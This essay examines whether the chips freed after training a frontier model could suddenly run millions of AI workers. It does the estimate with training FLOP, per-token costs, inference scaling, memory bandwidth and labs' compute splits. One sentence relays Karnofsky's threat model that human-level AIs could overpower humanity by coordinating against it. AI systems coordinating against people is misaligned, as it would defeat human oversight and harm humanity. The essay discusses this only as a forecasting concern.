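# Freed training clusters and the sudden deployment of AI labor: how to judge the claim

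## The claim and what would have to be true

A deployment overhang is hardware already in place that would let the number of working copies of an AI model jump as soon as the model is ready. The usual candidate is the cluster of chips that trained the model. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Several writers on AI have concluded that when training ends, a developer could use the same chips to run the new model as a workforce of millions. If so, much of the model's effect on the economy could arrive within days or weeks of its completion. The claim starts by dividing the computing available for training by the computing needed to run one copy, but it also depends on what AI companies do with their chips, which can be checked.

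### Training and inference

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consist of billions of numbers called parameters. During training, a developer has the model predict each next piece of a vast amount of text and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and the final training run produces the released version. Inference is running the finished model to do work, for customers or inside the company.

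Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Processing each token takes a great many arithmetic operations. One such operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), so the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Because chips vary, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projects that manufacturers could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030 (with a range of 20 million to 400 million), enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

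Writing one token takes about two FLOP for each parameter, as the forum essay *Counting AGIs* explains. Learning from one token takes only about three times that, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Training takes far more computing than running a single copy mainly because it involves so many tokens. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion of them, according to a forum user called devrandom in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024). A single copy writing 40 tokens a second would need almost 12,000 years to write that many, and the training run used about three times the computing that copy would use in that time. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar point in 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*, a 2023 interview. He said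 that if a system has trained on millions of days of experience, the same computing can run millions of copies for a day.

Training has a deadline, so this large total requires a large number of chips. *Counting AGIs* notes that frontier training runs commonly last around 100 days, and that developers avoid going past 180 because their hardware and software would be out of date by the end. To fit thousands of years' worth of running into a few months, a developer needs tens of thousands of chips working together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing, estimates that one instance of the finished model needs only a few dozen. The ratio of training chips to chips per instance also tends to grow with the model. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, pointed out that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computing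 to train, since developers also give bigger models more data, but only three times as much to run.

Tens of thousands divided by a few dozen is about a thousand, far short of millions. The claims reach millions because chips that hold one set of parameters can work on many conversations at once. devrandom assumes that a single H100 can produce 2,000 tokens a second from a mid-sized Llama 3, while one worker needs only 40. A "copy" in these claims is therefore a stream of work that shares its chips with other streams, and not every stream amounts to a worker. A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI running time that does what one human worker does, on tasks the AI can do. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates it by comparing the tokens that AIs process in a day with the tokens a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing.

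### Who made the claim

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, made the claim in 2022 in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wrote that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that went into creating it to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He calculated this by dividing an assumed total for training computation by the computation he assumed was needed to run each copy, adapting both figures from a forecasting report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. The result would equal roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Read closely, Karnofsky's claim is about how many copies that amount of computing could run, and it leaves open whether the chips used for training would be available as soon as training ended.

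In April 2023 the blog Planned Obsolescence, which Cotra ran with the journalist Kelsey Piper, applied the claim to AI labs, arguing that a lab could multiply its workforce 100,000 times. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson said he expected that once developers can train AI that replaces all the human workers at an AI lab, they will be able to use the training hardware "immediately" to run 100 million such systems.

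Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, brought the idea to a much larger audience. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the passage word for word. He writes that a developer could turn its training hardware over to running "millions of instances" of the finished model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matches the cluster sizes people project for about 2027. This claim is part of his definition of "powerful AI". He stipulates the millions of copies, then asks what a national security adviser should make of a new country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

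People often cite a 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, alongside these figures, but it should be kept separate. *Counting AGIs* quotes him as predicting perhaps 100 million human-equivalents "given inference GPU fleets by then". An inference fleet is the set of chips a developer already uses to serve its models to customers. A workforce on those chips could be just as large, but nobody would have to free a training cluster to get it.

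These statements also all compare the AI workers with groups of people. Karnofsky uses the world's working-age population, Planned Obsolescence uses a lab's staff, and Amodei uses a country. To show a sudden jump, one would have to compare the AI workers with the AI labor that was already at work the day before.

### Why the number of copies matters

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, calls the number of copies of a new model a key parameter for AI governance, because it affects the model's impact on the world as soon as it is ready. At one extreme, a single training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to the developer having a million copies of a model with it. Employers, regulators and safety researchers would then have very little time between the first human-level model and its mass use. *Counting AGIs* compares adding a hundred million AIs,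 each as productive as a typical American worker, to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. Karnofsky concluded that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity through sheer numbers if they coordinated against it.

If copies are expensive, researchers could study the first human-level systems, and world leaders could see them demonstrated, before they had transformed anything. Ord describes such a period, in which the systems cost more to run than the human labor they could replace. The same capability could therefore arrive with years of warning or almost none, depending on how its running cost compares with the cost of human labor, which has little to do with how intelligent the model is.

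### The older hardware overhang

Writers on AI were worrying about spare hardware well before anyone trained a model on tens of thousands of chips. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. In this older scenario, chips accumulate for other purposes while a crucial idea is missing. Once someone has the idea, the software can run almost immediately in data centers everywhere. In the opposite case, the software is developed while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is expensive to run and remains rare.

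The older idea also supported a policy argument that if the danger comes from unused chips, it is safer to develop advanced AI early, before more of them accumulate. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes this as an influential opinion. Sam Altman of OpenAI used it in 2023 as a reason for moving fast, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. The same page points out that if building AIs takes more computing than running them, an overhang appears anyway when training finishes.

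The second overhang comes from hardware the developer bought or rented to make the model, so it requires no undiscovered algorithm or stock of idle chips. Racing ahead would not obviously remove it, since every large training run would create it again. The useful evidence for assessing it is how AI companies divide their chips between jobs, whereas assessing the older overhang requires estimates of how efficient an undiscovered algorithm might be and how many chips the world owns.

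The two are easy to confuse. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post that urges writers to define the phrase or drop it, found no consensus on its meaning. A commenter there listed seven senses in which he used it, one of which was the gap between the computing needed to build AI and the computing needed to run it. Even devrandom, whose argument is entirely about training clusters, uses the 2018 definition. Here, "deployment overhang" means only the hardware that is in place when a model is finished and could run it immediately.

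### Five premises

For a freed training cluster to produce a sudden leap in AI labor, five things have to hold.

1. The chips could run many workers. This is the division that Karnofsky and Davidson performed, and it is sensitive to how much computing each worker needs. With inference scaling, a developer gets better answers by letting the model compute longer on each task. If each task takes 100 times the computing, Ord calculates, the new model can start on only 1% as many tasks.

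2. Few AI workers were running before. A million new workers is an enormous change if there were a thousand yesterday and a modest one if there were ten million. By October 2025 OpenAI already had the inference computing for millions of digital workers, Denain and colleagues estimated, though only on a narrow set of tasks. By June 2026 the top 1% of daily users of the coding agent Codex inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

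3. The cluster really falls free. When a final training run ends, the developer has other uses for the chips, such as experiments, data generation and the next model. These activities, together with training itself, make up its research compute. *Counting AGIs* allows that a company whose first human-level AI was inefficient might go straight back to training, to make a cheaper version.

4. The cluster can serve the model. A training cluster does one enormous job, and serving means answering a great many separate requests quickly. There is some reason for optimism, since inference spreads across sites more easily than training does, as Ord observes. But that is a general tendency, and it leaves open how well a particular cluster would do with a particular model.

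5. There is work for the new workers. Somebody has to want the output and be able to use it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* treats the supply of tokens as something one can calculate from existing chips, and demand as much harder to pin down, because it depends on what models can do and how fast people adopt them.

The outcome depends on which premise is false. If the training cluster is never freed, or can't be used for serving, the new model starts work only on the chips already serving models. If many AI workers were already running, the freed cluster may run a large number of copies but increase the total by only a small percentage. If there isn't enough work for the new copies, the extra capacity would sit idle or go back to research.

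Whether the claim holds also depends on whom the work is for. Outside customers have to discover what a new model can do, reorganize around it and pay for it. A developer that uses the copies for its own AI research needs no customers and may have a long list of experiments waiting, but running the copies would take chips away from those experiments. The claim could therefore be wrong about the wider economy and right about the lab, or the other way round. Planned Obsolescence's version was about the lab from the start.

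In the discussion under *Counting AGIs*, a commenter argued that the training cluster is the wrong pool of chips to count. A company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid every other customer for cloud computing, and its AIs would soon occupy most of the world's chips. Another commenter replied that customers first have to decide to spend their money, and that existing contracts tie up much of the hardware. Both could be right, over different periods. Renting most of the world's chips might happen very fast, but it requires deals that nobody has signed on the day training ends. The freed-cluster claim is about what a developer could do on that day with hardware it already controls.

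The next sections test the five premises in order, then discuss the developer's own research separately, and then estimate how large and sudden the jump would be.

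## Count the workers the freed chips could run

Dividing the total operations in the training run by the operations the finished model needs to do an hour of a person's work gives the hours of labor the freed chips could supply. Dividing those hours by the hours one person would work over the length of the run gives the number of workers. The length of the run is the right period because chips that did the whole computation in 100 days could do as much again in the next 100.

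hours of work = training FLOP ÷ FLOP per hour of human work

workers at once = hours of work ÷ (8 × days in the run)

The 8 stands for an eight-hour day, so a copy of a model that runs 24 hours a day counts as three workers. Worker-years of 2,000 hours, which allow for weekends and holidays, are easier to use for totals.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the progress in scaling up training since 2018 to longer runs. If a developer doubles a run's compute by training for twice as long, the first answer, the hours of work, also doubles. The number of workers at any one time stays the same, because the developer has no more chips than before.

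### Karnofsky's several hundred million

In a footnote to his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 317 million years. He rounded this to 300 million and described it as several hundred million copies running for about a year each. He chose the one-year period himself and did not divide by the length of the training run. Chips that did all that training in 100 days could run nearly 1.2 billion copies at once for 100 days.

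Both inputs come from Cotra's biological anchors report, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need, partly from estimates of what the human brain does. Karnofsky chose figures that represent human-level AI arriving early, rather than the report's central ones. He assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate. His training total is about ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036, and is at roughly the 30th percentile of what training would require under one of the report's methods. He notes that the central assumptions would give even more copies. Since each copy would then take about ten times as much computing to run, the central training requirement must be more than ten times his.

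Neither number is for a model that anyone has built. That was reasonable in 2022, when no model came close to doing a person's job, but we can now estimate the running costs and output of some existing models.

### The same sum with real models

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Epoch AI estimated how much computation GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in October 2025, needs to do an hour of human work. It guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters on each token. At two FLOP per parameter, that makes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Epoch AI based the number of tokens on tests by METR, a nonprofit that gives AI agents software tasks and compares their performance with the time people need for the same tasks. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP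 for an hour of human work.

The compute used for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is then enough for 170 million to 10 billion hours of software work, or about 80,000 to 5 million worker-years. If the run lasted 100 days, the same chips could do the work of 200,000 to 12.5 million people at once.

Karnofsky assumes that running each worker takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per hour, which is near the top of the range for GPT-5. He gets hundreds of millions of workers almost entirely because he assumes a training run 10,000 times larger than this one.

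The GPT-5 count could be too high because 10²⁶ is a round number, not the size of GPT-5's own run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that GPT-5's final run was smaller than its predecessor's. A model from a much larger run would probably also be larger and need more compute per token.

Chips usually do arithmetic less efficiently when serving a model than when training it. Epoch AI assumes they reach 5 to 30% of their rated speed in serving. If the training run reached 40%, the same chips would supply between an eighth and three quarters of the workers the division gives. Using less precise arithmetic for serving, which newer chips do faster, can recover some of the loss.

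### The largest run so far

In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, used more. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites New York Times figures of nearly an octillion calculations for Astra's training, fifty million times the 18 quintillion used for GPT-1. That works out to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

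The length of the run is less certain. *GPT 6*, a page of unofficial estimates, dates the main stage of training to about January to July 2026, with later stages continuing in August. If the run lasted roughly 180 days, each of 100,000 chips would have averaged about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is believable for current hardware.

If Astra took as much computation to run as GPT-5, the computation used to train it could supply 750,000 to 45 million worker-years. Astra probably takes more. As a rule of thumb, a model with nine times the training computation has about three times the parameters. Each Astra token would then take three times the computation, and the number of worker-years would fall to a third.

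| Assumptions | Training FLOP | FLOP per hour of human work | Worker-years | Workers at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, spread over one year | 10³⁰ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 billion | 950 million |
| GPT-5's running costs, 100-day run | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ | 80,000 to 5 million | 200,000 to 12.5 million |
| Astra's run at GPT-5's running costs, 180 days | 9 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ | 750,000 to 45 million | 1 million to 62 million |
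| Astra's run at three times GPT-5's running costs, 180 days | 9 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 250,000 to 15 million | 350,000 to 21 million |

A workforce of millions is therefore a plausible result for a cluster that exists today, on tasks the model can do. Hundreds of millions would take a much bigger training run. Epoch AI estimates that training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP is a little over four years away, well before Karnofsky's 2036. But the computation needed to run the model should rise too. If it grows with the square root of training computation, starting from the pairing of GPT-5 with 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would use enough computation for roughly 8 million to 500 million worker-years, compared with 1.4 billion under Karnofsky's assumptions. More efficient algorithms would raise the number, by an amount nobody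 can know in advance.

### How many tokens make a worker

Most of the spread in these ranges comes from how tokens are converted into hours of human work. Epoch AI tried two ways of making this conversion when it estimated how many workers OpenAI could run on the chips it already used for serving, about 480,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is the same for any chips.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens those chips produced. It divided their computing capacity by the computation GPT-5 needs per token and got 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, it multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages by an assumed 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for business customers, which gave 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

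One way to turn that into workers is to compare it with human thought. Epoch AI estimates that people think at around 380 words a minute, so someone who thinks for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. On that basis, OpenAI had 80 million digital workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, so the figure may be far too high or far too low. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a human would to translate a text, but far more to debug a program.

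The other method uses the METR tasks, which take 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work. An eight-hour day therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives OpenAI the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The METR conversion deserves more weight for software work because it is based on tasks the model did, but it covers only software tasks that the model can complete.

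An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, instead of counting tokens. For OpenAI's serving chips, that gives only about 100,000 workers, each running day and night. The figure is low because the method assumes a worker needs as much computation as a brain. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 needs much less than that for an hour of debugging, so the method undercounts workers for tasks GPT-5 can do. We can learn little from it about tasks GPT-5 can't do.

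Prices provide a check that doesn't require guessing the size of a secret model. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, takes METR's finding that $80 of model use did about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour, and compares it with the price of renting an H100. It arrives at half an hour of H100 time for each hour of expert labor. At the speed that Epoch AI's figures imply for a serving chip, that is about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is again toward the high end of the range for GPT-5.

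With chips running day and night, the price method gives six workers per H100, and Epoch AI's median gives about 15. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on the personal blog 01.me, counts only about two per chip, but it doesn't count a copy that runs around the clock as three workers, and it assumes its speeds without deriving them. At six to 15 workers per chip, a freed cluster of 100,000 H100s could run 600,000 to 1.5 million workers, and a cluster of newer chips would run proportionally more. This estimate points to the lower part of the range for Astra.

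All of these methods measure effort. Epoch AI calculated in a May 2026 report that Meta's 85,000 employees were each using about 1 million output tokens per day. By the METR conversion, that equals between an eighth of a worker and one and a quarter workers per employee, or up to 106,000 extra people. Meta may not have gotten anything like that much extra work, because tokens spent on failed attempts or unread drafts count the same as tokens that finish the job.

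### When better answers take more computing

Inference scaling is the most serious threat to the count. Developers usually make a model more capable by training it more, which takes more chips and leaves behind a bigger cluster. Longer reasoning adds no chips and uses more of them for each copy, hence Ord's figure of 1% as many copies for 100 times the computing per task. This is equivalent to running the original number of copies, each 100 times slower, because the cluster does the same amount of work per day.

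By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from text. A hundredfold increase in inference is therefore worth about a 25-fold increase in training. A developer that took the training route would have a cluster 25 times as powerful and, by the square-root rule, a model that needs five times as much computing to run, so it could run five times as many copies as before. A developer that reached the same ability through longer reasoning would still have its old cluster and could run only a hundredth as many copies. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas, and the gain from extra reasoning varies a lot between tasks. It is largest for long, methodical work whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. A developer could use 1,000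 times the usual computing on a hard proof and nothing extra on routine questions, so a real workforce might combine a few copies that use a lot of computing with many that use little.

Each tenfold increase in inference can also raise the cost of using a model by up to ten times. Earlier trends suggest that the first human-level systems would be far cheaper than people, so their owner could run them at a large profit and use the proceeds to rent more chips. Enough inference scaling would eliminate that profit and lead to the period Ord describes, when such systems cost more than people.

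Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks roughly 30,000 tokens' worth of words in an hour. GPT-5 already uses 3 to 33 times as many on a software task that would take a person an hour. This extra reasoning is why the METR conversion gives far fewer workers than the comparison with human thought.

*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an Nvidia blog post (Koparkar, 2026), cites data showing that AI agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. An agent that searches company filings, has a second agent run the valuations and writes up a recommendation does a far bigger job than a chatbot answering a question, so the workforce estimate shouldn't be divided by 15. Ord's reduction applies only if the tokens needed for a fixed amount of human work go up, and OpenRouter's comparison doesn't measure that.

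Cost is a better test. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging that would cost $50 to $100 in an engineer's pay cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. Another hundredfold increase in computing per task would raise that to $100 to $1,000, making the model more expensive than the engineer. A tenfold increase would mostly leave it cheaper.

By May 2026 the margin may have narrowed. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some of its engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. That is $60 per million output tokens, with the cost of input tokens included. If Opus needed as many tokens as GPT-5 for an hour's work, the hour would cost $6 to $60, and the upper end overlaps with the engineer's pay. Part of the increase comes from including input tokens, which the GPT-5 estimate leaves out. Opus may also need fewer tokens than GPT-5.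 These are retail prices, and a developer using its own chips pays only their running costs.

So on ordinary software tasks, Ord's expensive period had not arrived by 2026. But these prices are a weak guide to what it would cost to run the first model that can do a new kind of job. METR found that over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would, but that figure excludes failed runs. Developers also have the most reason to use extra computing on tasks a model can only just manage, and the first human-level systems would by definition be doing such tasks. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for those systems, when the training cluster first becomes free.

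The penalty might not last long. According to caseymilkweed, the price of text from a model as good as GPT-4 fell from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years. At that rate, a hundredfold penalty would disappear in about a year and a half. A developer can also use the extra inference during training, when slow, careful reasoning can produce examples that teach a new model to give similar answers quickly. Ord describes how Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating this step many times. The reasoning then becomes a training expense, and the finished copies are cheap to run again. In either case, the large workforce would arrive with later, cheaper versions of the model rather than on the first day.

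### Memory, and the price of speed

Counting FLOP also assumes that arithmetic limits the chips. When a model is generating text, the limit is usually how fast the chips can read data from memory. Epoch AI works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so this takes 0.87 milliseconds. But a single read provides the next token for every conversation in progress.

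Each conversation adds some time, because the chips keep a record of its text so far, called the KV cache, and read it back for every new token. With about 8,500 tokens of text, that adds only half a microsecond. In this idealized arithmetic, one conversation needs 0.87 milliseconds per token and 870 conversations together need about 1.3. The first copy of a model on a rack therefore accounts for most of the time, and each of the next several hundred adds very little. Beyond about 870, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding conversations only slows the others down. When each conversation contains 25,000 tokens of text, which is typical for a coding agent, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 conversations.

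Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs and concluded that real chips achieve about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a further fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. It then estimated how much output the 3.4 million GB200 chips and their successors, the GB300s, sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all served Kimi. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the total was 20 billion output tokens a second. Raising the input to 128,000 tokens cut the total by a factor of 40, to 500 million.

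Scaling these figures down to 100,000 chips, about the size of Astra's cluster, gives a second count of workers that doesn't start from training FLOP. With 25,000 tokens of input, the chips would generate about 15 trillion tokens a day, enough for 1.9 million to 19 million workers by the METR conversion. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could support 160,000 to 1.6 million. The chips would support fewer workers running on a leading model, since Epoch AI thinks Kimi is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which predates Astra.

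On the other hand, the estimate assumes that chips process every request from scratch, whereas agents mostly add a little to a long record that the chips have already processed. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) published a benchmark of agent work in which chips could reuse more than 95% of the stored record, so the penalty for long inputs is probably well below 40-fold. They also report that long, multi-step agent work now dominates the traffic on commercial AI services, so the long-input figures are the relevant ones for a workforce.

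For the same reason, a count based on FLOP goes out of date as chips change. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips on their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic. Li used that measure in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A conversion from 2025 would therefore understate what a newer cluster can do. Koparkar reports a much larger gain from Nvidia's own measurements, with its Vera Rubin racks doing up to 30 times as much agent work per unit of power as GB300 racks.

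A developer also has to choose between many copies and fast ones. When a rack handles fewer conversations, each gets its tokens sooner, but the chips still have to read all the parameters, so total output falls. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models this as a trade-off between the cost per token and the speed of a single copy, accounting for arithmetic, memory, network capacity and delays. Counts of copies often leave out speed, or assume a high speed without reducing the count to allow for it.

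Amodei's "country of geniuses" has millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed users accept, and at that speed a copy writes 126,000 tokens an hour. If it needed as many tokens as GPT-5, it would do between 0.125 and 1.25 hours of human work in that time. To work at ten times human speed, it would have to write 280 to 2,800 tokens a second. Several copies could share a job to finish it sooner, but only if the job divides into parts that don't depend on each other, and they would use just as much of the cluster.

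The 350,000 to 21 million workers estimated for Astra's cluster are equivalent to 120,000 to 7 million copies running non-stop at human speed. At ten times human speed, the cluster could run at most 12,000 to 700,000 copies, and fewer if running them that fast is less efficient. Amodei was describing the clusters of about 2027, which should be several times larger. Even so, running millions of copies at ten times human speed would require the compute used per copy to be near the bottom of the estimated range. Running them at 100 times human speed would require a far larger cluster or a far more efficient model than any in these figures.

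## Compare them with the chips already serving users

A developer that frees a training cluster already runs AI workers on the chips that serve its users, so how much the cluster adds depends on how many of those chips it has. This comparison is easier than estimating the number of workers. Estimates of the computing GPT-5 needs to do an hour of human work vary about sixtyfold, but the same figure applies to both sets of chips, so it cancels out. If a developer serves users with 500,000 chips and frees another 100,000 of the same kind, it can run 20% more workers, whether each chip supports two workers or a hundred.

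The same comparison applies to a new model, even though it may do work that no earlier model could. Any number of AI workers is enormous next to the zero available for that job the day before, but the developer doesn't need the training cluster to deploy them, since it can load the new model onto chips that were running the old one. To find out what the freed cluster contributes, one has to compare the workforce on the inference fleet alone with the workforce on the fleet and the cluster together, which is still a ratio of chips.

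So we need to know how AI companies divide their computing between serving users and research. They rarely disclose this, according to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), and most of what is publicly known comes from press reports and stock-market filings.

### How developers have split their spending

The most detailed breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI worked from reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on computing for training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. The research figure was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the figure, which brought training and research to $5 billion and made inference about 26% of the total. Without the doubling, inference would be 31%.

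These numbers come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI thinks they are about right, partly because spending $1.8 billion on serving, against revenue of around $3.7 billion, would leave OpenAI a believable margin of 50%. More seriously, the numbers leave out Microsoft, which was running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and for customers of its Azure cloud. Epoch AI guesses that this cost Microsoft less than OpenAI spent on its own serving. Even if the two amounts were equal, total spending on inference would have been $3.6 billion, still less than spending on research.

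In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes about $8 billion of that to research. Neither figure includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that these chips would add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and 50% at most. The September documentation treats 25% as a high estimate. If they did add 25%, inference used about 60% of all the computing devoted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI can't switch Microsoft's chips to research, but they run AI workers, so they belong in the baseline.

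Epoch AI estimates that serving users took 40% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It relied on a report by The Information that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training models that year and had a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. The other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, was the cost of providing the service, and Epoch AI counts all of it as inference. Some of that money may have gone on things other than chips, which would lower serving's share. The Information's figures were "optimistic" projections from December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate somewhat speculative.

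Anthropic's accounts cover more of its serving than OpenAI's do. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing and books the revenue, so the 40% includes this kind of serving, which OpenAI's figures leave out.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Their figures are more reliable than any available for the American companies, and even more lopsided.

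| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

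Inference did not clearly exceed research in any of these cases. Z.ai's 5% probably reflects how few paying customers it had, since its revenue for the half-year was only $27 million. OpenAI's share roughly doubled in a year, as one would expect of a company whose customers were multiplying, but this is only two years of data from one company.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation. Denain and Wu point out that chips running experiments sit idle more than chips in a final training run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A billion dollars of research therefore buys less computation than a billion dollars of final training. This matters little for the freed-cluster question, because a chip that was idle half the time in research could still run full time when serving users.

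### How many chips that is

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each of the five largest frontier developers was using at the end of 2025, for research and serving combined.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
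| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | A memo by OpenAI that put it at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Company statements about its Memphis data centers |

The OpenAI figure is the most solid. Epoch AI converted the power capacity into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time, then checked the result against OpenAI's cloud bill, which implied 1.64 million. If half the chips were serving users, OpenAI's inference fleet had about 870,000 H100-equivalents, well above the 480,000 that Epoch AI used in October 2025 to estimate OpenAI's digital workforce. OpenAI's computing power was quadrupling every year, so a gap of a few months explains only part of the difference. At 15 digital workers per chip,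 the rate implied by the October estimate, the larger fleet could run about 13 million on the tasks GPT-5 can do.

The inference fleet also grew much faster than research compute. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If 26% of them were serving users, as that year's spending suggests, the inference fleet grew from about 100,000 to 870,000 in twelve months, while research compute tripled. Comparing a new cluster with the previous year's fleet would greatly overstate what the cluster adds.

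Anthropic's 40% would mean about 480,000 H100-equivalents for serving and 710,000 for research, but this estimate is shakier. Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025, yet it had around three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity in December, if OpenAI's memo about its competitor is accurate. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, such as cheaper chips or a lot of capacity arriving late in the year. If the capacity arrived late, the average split for 2025 may not apply to the chips Anthropic had in December.

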